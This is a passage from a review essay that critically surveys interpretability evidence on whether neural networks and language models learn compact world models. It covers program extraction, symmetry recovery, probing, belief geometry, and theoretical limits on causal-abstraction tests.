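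Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either method. The patterns show when the model combines shuffles, but not how it computes the result of combining two of them. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a table covering every pair of shuffles would have 14,400 entries. A model that followed the pairwise schedule exactly could still use such a table at every step. There was some evidence that, in the models with the shortcut, the way they combined two shuffles was brittle and perhaps memorised.

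### Turning a transformer back into code

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting positions in a sequence and combining what they contain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a compiler turns RASP programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract RASP programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

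The extraction method first rewrites the whole network as a program. This rewrite is exact if layer normalisation, one of the network's operations, can be replaced by a linear operation. The program has a separate variable for every route through the network, so it can be enormous. The method then deletes whatever has little effect on the predictions and replaces learned matrices with standard operations where possible. An extraction counts as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions throughout at least 90 per cent of test inputs.

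One network trained to find the most common character in a string was converted into a program of 56 lines, and a larger one into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Simplification reduced both to the same three-line program, which described what the networks did despite their very different numbers of parameters.

A four-line program describes a network that learned strings of correctly nested brackets up to four deep. The program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, these fractions are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. There is only one start marker, so dividing the difference between the first two fractions by the third gives the current depth, 2. The program allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if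 it is zero.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs, and extraction worked for those networks on all eight. It also worked for networks that handled the longer inputs on 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no network handled the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that networks which generalise to longer inputs often contain simple programs.

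The successes support that conclusion better than the failures do. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but not three, where it failed at the step that makes layer normalisation linear. It is unlikely that only the network for depth three lacked a short program. The number of lines is also a poor measure of length, because one line can contain a large matrix or a complicated learned function. The second line of the bracket program is such a function, and the researchers interpreted it by looking at its output on sample inputs. Comparing these programs with the earlier bit counts would require adding up the bits in every matrix and function, plus those needed to correct the program's output on up to 10 per cent of inputs.

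### Recovering symmetries

Ruffini argues that learning the symmetries of data recovers the generator. LieGG, a method that Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) present in *LieGG*, extracts continuous symmetries from a trained network. It looks for a matrix h such that moving each input x slightly in the direction hx leaves the network's output F unchanged:

Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0 for every input x in the data.

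Suppose F(x, y) = x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the unit circle. Its gradient is (2x, 2y). A rotation moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), and the dot product of these two vectors is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the method finds rotation. With real data, each input gives one linear equation for the entries of h, and a standard matrix calculation finds the best solutions.

The method accurately recovered rotations from a network trained on an artificial function of two five-dimensional vectors. On images of rotated handwritten digits, a six-layer network had learned something close to pure rotation, while a smaller two-layer network had learned rotation mixed with some stretching and shearing. Across many networks, those with less error in their learned symmetries tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were moderate (−0.49 and −0.31 for two measures of that error). Moskalev and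 colleagues note that equally accurate networks can differ in the symmetries they have learned.

A symmetry is only part of a generator. Every function of the distance from the centre has the same rotational symmetry as the circle, so knowing the symmetry doesn't identify the function. For images, the researchers limited the search to transformations that four numbers can describe. The method also finds only continuous symmetries, so it could not find the ten bit flips that generate all the strings of the zero-one-random process.

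### One picture, two networks

A network can also produce perfectly regular output without using the regularity internally. Kumar and colleagues show this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid.

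Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. To see how each network builds its picture, the researchers drew the activation of every neuron across all the pixels. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and the neurons show only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the two halves do not match until the last layer, and the patterns in earlier layers are patchy and disorderly.

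Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or closed an eye, and the rest of the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They call the trained network's kind of organisation "fractured", because the network computes the same thing separately in different places, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others.

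The Picbreeder network still looked more orderly than the trained network when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They tried this because the trained network might be just as orderly when viewed that way. The difference also remained when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one describes the neurons. But they judged order mostly by eye and did not measure the description length of either network. The best evidence that the Picbreeder network is more compact is that it has fewer distinct patterns.

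It is less clear how far the result applies to other networks. The trained network was given only one picture, and its training neither rewarded a short description nor required it to draw anything else. The modular addition network was trained with weight decay and had to answer new questions, and it learned an orderly rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and they propose testing this. Their evidence from large models is weaker. In three attempts at each, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. This could be because it has separate procedures for adding different kinds of objects, or because a single procedure sometimes receives the wrong numbers.

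Outputs alone therefore cannot establish compactness. The two skull networks produce the same outputs, and a large enough lookup table could match the generator on any test of limited length. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can agree on everything one observes and still respond differently when someone intervenes to change them. Changing weights exposed the difference between the skull networks. Further training might expose it too, for example by measuring how many steps each network needs to learn a skull with a wider mouth.

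## Can such models be found in language models, where the true generator is unknown?

Most of the tests so far need a known generator, and nobody can write one down for English text. For a language model, researchers therefore can't compute an exact belief to fit a probe to, or predict exactly how an edit should change the model's output.

Researchers can still probe for facts they know from elsewhere, such as where a city is. Much of the work on language models began this way. More recently, researchers have planted a hidden variable in ordinary text, searched a model's activations for the shapes that beliefs would form, and put a simple random process into the prompt.

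### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to predict locations and dates from language models' activations. With the largest Llama-2 model, the R² on held-out examples was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. It was 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines.

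Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated the objection that a probe may need to know only which country each place is in. If a model had a separate feature for each country, a probe could multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add up the results, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, with 0.5 for random guessing. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the missing country. The probe usually put that country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which they called weak evidence for a map. Word associations could produce the same result, because neighbouring countries share much of their vocabulary.

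The timeline has the same weakness as the map. Barenholtz found that fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles predicted the year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B did, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82. Guessing the average year for the person's century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years. Within centuries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true years was 0.12. Llama-2 did better than the fixed vectors when Barenholtz left out whole periods, but its R² was only 0.19.

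Dates may not lie along a straight line in the activations either. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a curve to Llama-2-7B's representations of the release dates of about 29,500 works. The wave patterns that Karkada and colleagues derived for maps also predict a rippled curve for historical years.

Gurnee and Tegmark's most direct evidence that a model uses the dates it represents comes from one neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation varies with release dates. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written and fixed the neuron's activation at different values, which changed the predicted decade in all three examples. However, a list of dates or coordinates contains no rules for how anything changes. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such representations are ingredients of a causal world model but do not amount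 to one.

### A hidden variable planted in English

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea adds a hidden variable to English instead of looking for the ones already there. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N.

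N is often in the thousands, but for any one token nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers call the directions "features" because many of them become active for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

Jerpelea chose eight unrelated features of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the "teacher". While the teacher wrote text, Jerpelea added the direction of one feature to its activations at every token, which slightly changed its choice of words. The hidden state is which of the eight directions is active. The states form a ring, and at each token the state stays the same with probability 0.95 or moves to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasts about 20 tokens on average. The teacher wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, and Jerpelea used them to train a "student" transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch.

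The experimenter knows the ring and can calculate the probability that the teacher would give each token in each state, so the update used for Mess3 also gives an ideal observer's beliefs here. A linear probe on the student recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and the state it rated most probable was correct for 57.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The ideal observer reached 76.2 per cent, but it used the teacher's exact probabilities, which the student had to learn from the text.

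Much of this score does not depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a control student on text with the same eight directions, but with jumps to the other seven states equally likely. This student reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52 per cent on the same documents. Recognising the active direction from the last few words is evidently enough for most of the score, and knowledge of the ring accounts for at most the remaining 0.08 of R². The two students did equally well before the first switch in each document, where the two kinds of text have the same statistics. This supports the idea that the difference comes from the ring.

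### A ring made of leftovers

Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the eight states themselves in a ring. In the first attempt, Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The averages formed a ring in the correct order.

This ring was misleading. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour, so the average for state 3 would include traces of states 2 and 4, and each state's average would move towards those of its neighbours.

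A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the network gives each state its own direction eᵢ, with all eight perpendicular, so that no two states are closer than any others. If a tenth of each average comes from each neighbour, the averages are

cᵢ = 0.8eᵢ + 0.1eᵢ₋₁ + 0.1eᵢ₊₁.

These averages form a perfect ring along their two main directions, which account for 41 per cent of their variance, even though the network has no ring. A short memory of recent text can therefore look exactly like knowledge of the generator's structure.

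To remove the traces, Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, when there was no earlier state to remember. The ring disappeared from the two main directions. Jerpelea then looked for a ring in any other plane by fitting

cᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8),

where u and v can be any two directions. At one of the later layers, this fit explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, and Jerpelea repeated the fit for all of them. The true order fitted best. For the control with uniform jumps and for another student trained on text with no added directions, the true order came out near the middle.

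The average fit over all 2,520 orders must be 2/7 of the variance (about 29 per cent), so the ring is a small part of how the student arranges the states. But if a network had no trace of the ring, the true order would fit best only about once in 2,520 times.

This ring may still come from the student's beliefs about the current state. Even before the first switch, an observer cannot be sure that no switch has happened. If the document is in state 3, the observer will consider states 2 and 4 more likely than the states on the far side of the ring, which again moves each state's average towards those of its neighbours. But for this to happen, the network must have learned which states are neighbours.

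The experiment goes beyond Mess3 because the student had to find the hidden variable among everything else that affects the choice of words in English. However, the variable is an eight-state Markov chain that the experimenter wrote, and Jerpelea did not intervene to test whether the student uses its beliefs. We also don't know whether the hidden variables already in English behave anything like this one.

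### Looking for triangles

Possible beliefs about three states form a triangle, and those about four form a tetrahedron. Such shapes, for any number of states, are called simplices. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without deciding in advance what the states might be.

Levinson started with the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the model and grouped features whose directions lay close to the same low-dimensional space. For each group, Levinson used another network to find a few extreme points whose weighted averages could approximate every activation. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, like the probabilities in a belief. Thirteen groups looked enough like a triangle or tetrahedron to test further.

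The method found all five sets of beliefs in a small transformer trained at once on five machines much like those of Shai and colleagues, with an average R² of 0.61. But both results come from the best of many settings, which researchers can't choose this way when they don't know the true beliefs.

A group of features can form a triangle without encoding a belief, since three features might just become active in three different contexts. Levinson argues that the best single feature would then predict the model's output as well as the position in the triangle does. The main test therefore compared how well the position and each separate feature predicted the log-probabilities of 50 tokens. The position did better for five of the thirteen groups. It did so near the corners of the triangle for three groups and in the interior for four, with two groups counted in both.

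Levinson also made random groups of features, three of which passed the search for triangles. Almost certainly, none of these three passed the prediction test in the interior. The caption of the results table says that one did, but the table gives all three a p-value of 1.00 there, and the main text and abstract both say that none passed. But three groups are a very small control. If the five passes had fallen at random among the sixteen groups, all three random groups would have failed 29 per cent of the time.

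The prediction test also fails to rule out the explanation it was designed to exclude, that the features mark separate contexts. Suppose three features mark three equally common contexts, with no mixtures, and a token has log-probabilities of −1, −3 and −5 in them. The position in the triangle identifies the context, so it predicts all three values perfectly. The best single feature can separate only one context from the other two, which gives an R² of 0.75, so three separate contexts would pass the test. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be fairer, since a position in a triangle has two independent coordinates.

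One of the five groups also scored highest when Levinson steered the model towards different corners and had another language model judge the resulting text. It scored 0.419, and the best random group scored 0.358. Levinson left out the other four groups because their corners had no labels that the judge could recognise reliably.

The corners of this group seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering worked between the third-person and first-person corners, but the judge could not recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. Inside the triangle, where the model would be uncertain between the states, position had essentially no predictive power (an average R² of −0.003), while the best single feature reached 0.093. This looks more like a set of grammatical categories than a belief about them. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and points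 out that nobody has a dataset with known answers for such variables. Of the three newer approaches, this is the only one that studies an existing language model on natural text, and it has the weakest evidence for beliefs.

### Numbers in a prompt

The third approach is to prompt the model with the output of a known generator. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (spread) of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities were close to the true ones.

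The activations varied smoothly with the mean and the spread. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean and kept the spread fixed, the activations moved along a curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. The high accuracy at the first layer suggests that much of the task is simple, since one layer of attention can average many of the numbers.

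The mean was then changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value. Its predicted spread first grew, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An ideal observer that assumed all the numbers came from one normal distribution would adapt much more slowly. After 300 new numbers, it would predict a mean of 392 and a spread of 196.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model does not match this observer, but an observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly. So would a predictor with no model of changes that simply gave more weight to recent numbers. If the old numbers have a total weight of w, such a predictor has

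mean = 300w + 700(1 − w),
spread² = 100² + 400²w(1 − w).

When w has fallen to 0.05, the mean is 680, which is nearly right, but the spread is still 133. A weighted average of recent numbers therefore explains why the spread grows and why it settles later than the mean. It doesn't explain why, when the distribution switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to later switches. The model would do this if it had learned to expect them.

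The model may also be keeping more than a mean and a spread. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted numbers approximately by smoothing a histogram of the ones they had seen. Testing the model on numbers from a distribution with two peaks would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that kept only the mean and spread would predict a single peak between the two.

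They also steered the model's last layer from a mean of 300 towards 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean but made the distribution much too wide. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. This result is useful for steering models, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons with a belief, because the network converts its last layer almost directly into next-token probabilities.

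The task does not require the curve. The logarithm of a normal distribution is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging two such logarithms, with means 300 and 700 and the same spread σ, gives the logarithm of a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread, up to a constant. If the model's next-token scores had exactly this form, a straight line in those scores would be enough.

### Words on a grid

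Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, did a similar experiment with a process that has distinct states. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and took a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting sequence of words. As the sequence grew longer, the model got good at predicting a valid next word, and its average activations for the 16 words formed a grid. When the words were days of the week, linked in a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions of variation in the activations still showed the usual weekly order, and the next two showed the new ring.

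Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model infers the structure of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In a random walk, the copied word is always a neighbour of the current word. Switching off these heads made the model much worse at the task.

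Recent context could also produce the grid in the activations, as it produced Jerpelea's false ring. The previous word in a walk is always a neighbour on the graph. If the activations for each word retain a little information about the previous word, averaging them will move neighbouring words closer together.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found both shapes in the activations, in separate directions. They also replaced the model's final activations after a ring walk with those from a grid walk that ended on the same word. The model then favoured that word's neighbours on the grid, including words that had never appeared next to it in the ring walk.

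The second result is not evidence against copying, because the replacement activations came from a prompt that contained a long walk on the grid. The model could have copied those pairs from that walk, and the replacement would have transferred the copied prediction. Their measure of how closely the activations follow the graph does not support their claim either. Lower values mean a closer match, but the value for the ring rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, a change smaller than the reported uncertainty.

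A better test would use walks too short to cross every edge of the grid. A model that had inferred the grid from the rest of the walk would favour a neighbour that had not yet appeared next to the current word, a preference that copying alone would not produce.

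## What can these tests not establish, even in principle?

Better controls and larger samples could settle many of the open questions about particular networks, but some limits on these tests would remain even if a researcher had unlimited data and could read every weight.

### Proving that no short description exists

No program can calculate the length of the shortest description of every string. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, apply the first program to each, and print the first string that has no description shorter than a million bits. If the two programs together took up 10,000 bits, they would be a 10,000-bit description of that string, which is a contradiction.

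Upper limits are easier to get, because any program that prints a string provides one. A computer can improve the limit by running all shorter programs in parallel and checking whether any of them prints the string. The limit eventually reaches the length of the shortest such program, but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Gregory Chaitin showed that proofs are also limited in this way, since for any consistent set of axioms there is a number of bits such that no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string needs more.

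These tests can therefore show that a network's behaviour has a short description, but they generally can't rule one out. The five frequencies found in the modular addition network show that its behaviour has a short description. Othello-GPT might have one too, however many local rules are found in it. A short description can be ruled out only for restricted kinds of description. For example, the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the exact number of states that a deterministic finite automaton needs.

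### The choice of language

The lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose languages can differ by up to the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. A 10,000-bit interpreter would add only 0.001 per cent to a billion-bit description, but it is more than 800 times as long as the 12-bit generator of the zero-one-random process.

For small models, the constant can reverse which of two models is shorter. The five local rules that predict the zero-one-random process take slightly more room than the three-state cycle in an ordinary code, but less in a language that has those rules as a single built-in command.

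Something similar may apply to the modular addition network. Its cosines seem roundabout in an ordinary programming language, where one can write "add, then subtract 113 if necessary". But a one-layer transformer has no instruction for "if necessary", and it can easily look up cosines and multiply them. In a language made of the transformer's own operations, the cosine formula might be the shorter program.

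Upper limits are still useful when the gap is large. The network's frequencies and weights take about 102 bits. Suppose the formula and a routine for calculating cosines take another 5,000 bits. In any other language, the same behaviour can then be described in at most 5,102 bits plus the length of an interpreter. That is shorter than the full 87,000-bit table of sums unless the interpreter takes more than about 82,000 bits.

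One could still choose a language with the whole table built in, but defining that language would take about as many bits as writing out the table, so it is reasonable to fix a language with a short definition before looking at the network. This doesn't help decide between the cycle and the five rules, because building either one into a language takes very few bits.

### Two generators of the same data

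Even with an agreed language, the data may not determine the generator. Here are two hidden Markov models with two states each.

| State | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emits 1 and stays in A, or emits 0 and moves to B, with equal probability | Emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability |
| B | Emits 1 and moves to A | Emits 0 and moves to A |

With either machine, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. If both start in A with probability 2/3, any given string is equally likely under both.

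After a 1, an observer who knows the rules of machine 1 is certain that it is in state A, and after a 0, that it is in state B. An observer who knows the rules of machine 2 thinks A and B equally likely after a 1 and is certain of A after a 0. If p is the first observer's probability for A and q is the second's, then q = 1 − p/2 after every history. A linear probe that recovers p perfectly can therefore recover q perfectly with different weights. Counting bits doesn't distinguish the machines either, since both have two states and three possible moves. Only intervening on the machine itself can tell them apart. If someone set it to B, machine 1 would emit 1 and machine 2 would emit 0.

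Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, reply that a network has access only to the data, not to the choice of generator. The arrangement of beliefs in the smallest models depends only on the process, up to a linear transformation like the one from p to q. This is a good reason to expect different networks to learn similar encodings, but it also means that a probe can establish only what the past implies about the future, not which hidden states produced the data.

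A stricter definition of "model" can restore a unique answer. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) describes the ε-machine, which puts all histories with the same predictions into one state. If we require that a model's current state and the next symbol always determine its next state, the ε-machine is the unique smallest model of a process. Machine 1 meets this requirement, but machine 2 doesn't, because it can emit a 1 from A and end up in either state. However, the requirement also rules out the three-state generator of Mess3, and the ε-machine for Mess3 needs infinitely many states.

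### Generators that are not classical

The smallest generator of a process can be smaller if more kinds of model are allowed. In a hidden Markov model, the tables for updating beliefs contain only probabilities. A generalised hidden Markov model uses the same update formula but allows negative numbers in the tables, as long as no string gets a negative probability. Models that store their state in a finite quantum system are a special case of generalised models. Riechers and colleagues cite proofs that finite quantum models can generate some processes that no finite hidden Markov model can, and that finite generalised models can generate still more.

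One of their examples is the Bloch Walk, the four-symbol process that Shai and colleagues later ran alongside Mess3. A single quantum bit can generate it, but no finite hidden Markov model can. The observer's state is a point (x, z) in a disk. With the values used in the experiments, the paper's matrices give these probabilities for the next symbol:

P(0) = (1 + 0.275z)/4, P(1) = (1 − 0.275z)/4,
P(2) = (1 + 0.275x)/4, P(3) = (1 − 0.275x)/4.

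After a 0, the point moves to

z′ = (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z), x′ = −0.962x/(1 + 0.275z),

and the rules for the other symbols are similar. So two numbers and a few short formulas replace an infinite set of hidden states. Another example, the Moon process, has no finite quantum model either, but does have a three-dimensional generalised one.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on these processes and fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the observer's state. They compared the angles between pairs of fitted states with the true angles. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the smallest models. For a classical approximation that uses only the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. Untrained networks gave a much poorer fit.

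The Bloch Walk result has the same weakness as the Mess3 fractal, because the next-symbol probabilities alone determine both x and z. Also, the fact that one classical approximation fits poorly doesn't rule out that others fit well.

These networks do ordinary arithmetic, and nothing quantum happens inside them. No finite dataset can prove that the generator isn't classical, because a large enough hidden Markov model can match the probabilities of all strings up to any fixed length. A claim that a network has found "the smallest generator" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of generator are allowed.

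### If any map is allowed

Many intervention experiments follow the same pattern. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable, such as whether the first two items in a list are equal. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the variable's value with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does for every pair of inputs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm under a standard called causal abstraction.

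A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers first use a map to convert the activations into new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and convert back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, this test establishes almost nothing, because under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, every layer retains enough information to identify the input, some activations at each layer lead to each possible output, and the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

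The map in the proof works as follows:

1. It gives each activation vector that occurs in practice new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore always determines the variable's value.
2. Swapping a coordinate creates a combination that no real input produces, such as one coordinate from input 17 and the rest from input 5. The map is free to convert this combination back into any unused activations.
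3. It picks activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give for that combination.

The map thus contains the right answer to every intervention, covering more than a million ordered pairs for the 1,024 strings of the zero-one-random process. By this standard, a network that had stored all the strings in a table could count as implementing the three-state cycle.

Trained maps came close to this in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested an algorithm for deciding who receives an object in sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights. It also matched models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that never learned the task, though the match was worse after training than before.

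### The case for simple maps

Philosophers faced this problem with early theories of computation, which said that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the states of the two (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger and colleagues think the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

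One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. The map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The researchers describe the map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Restricting the map to linear functions also leaves much less room for stored answers, since a linear map on 16 activations has only 256 entries. With linear maps, the match between the algorithm and the largest language model improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But if a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Adding the map's description length to the total, as Voita and Titov did for probes, would at least count the million stored answers against the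 map.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no connections to later layers. Another direction determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can define a coordinate halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction.

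Suppose n is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model uses a plural verb when n is above 0. If we take a sentence about a man and replace its halfway coordinate with the value from a sentence about a woman, n rises by 1 to 0.5, and the verb changes to "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model. In this example, swapping the coordinate between two sentences about women would expose the error, because the swap changes nothing and the model still answers "is".

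The paper also reports such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In both cases, the researchers trained the map to produce the desired outputs. The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because Nanda and colleagues fitted each direction to the state of the board, not to the moves they wanted after the edit.

### Many explanations of one network

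Several simple explanations may also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods use different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of how the network works.

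The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs by themselves, and they found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also tried to locate two candidate algorithms in the network, and found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

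As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only those with the fewest parts still left more than one.

XOR is an unusually weak test because, apart from small random noise, it has only four inputs, and many different gates behave alike on so few. The modular addition network had to handle 12,769 pairs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They don't claim the same numbers would apply to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

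They also ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation that predicts and controls a network's behaviour is useful even if others do so equally well. For compactness, the answer depends on the claim. One short explanation that reproduces the network's behaviour is enough to bound the description length of that behaviour from above, even if other explanations also reproduce it. But claiming that the network actually works this way requires ruling out the alternatives.

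### When many tasks determine the variables

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives conditions under which a network can recover the hidden variables behind its input. It assumes that the input is an invertible function of d hidden variables, each −1 or +1. The network learns to compute d values from the input and uses them to solve many tasks. It could solve every task using scrambled versions of the hidden variables, so accuracy alone can't guarantee that it finds the original ones.

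They solve this by preferring simple functions. Any function of variables that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. Suppose one network represents two latent variables as z₁ and z₂, while another uses z₁ and the product z₁z₂. The second network can still recover z₂ by multiplying its two values, because z₁² = 1 and so z₁ × z₁z₂ = z₂.

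| Task | Degree using z₁ and z₂ | Degree using z₁ and z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Output z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Output z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |

If the three tasks are equally common, the average degree is the same for both networks. If the first two tasks each make up 40 per cent of the total and the third 20 per cent, the average is 1.2 with the original variables and 1.4 with the alternative ones, so a preference for low degree favours the original variables.

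Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. No encoding that retains the necessary information has an advantage when all possible tasks are equally likely. If simple tasks are even slightly more common, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers every latent variable, apart from their order and signs, as the number of tasks goes to infinity. With only one task, computing the latent variables first never lowers the total degree.

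The theorem needs strong assumptions. Every combination of latent variable values must occur, the network must solve every task exactly, and training must find the lowest total degree. Some tasks must also have degree 1, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary. The input must determine the latent variables, so the theorem doesn't cover processes like Mess3, where the observer never becomes certain of the state. It doesn't cover Othello boards either, because it allows only one input for each setting of the variables, and many sequences of moves lead to the same board.

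The result also depends on which functions the network can represent simply. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the network's design makes different functions easy to represent, the simplest solution can be a scrambled version of the variables. In a small experiment, they replaced half of a network's usual activation functions with x and x². The modified network was much better at extending polynomials beyond the training range, and a transformer with the same change made smaller errors when predicting the motion of objects with new speeds and sizes. These tests measured prediction error, so they are stronger evidence that design matters than that the networks recovered the latent variables.
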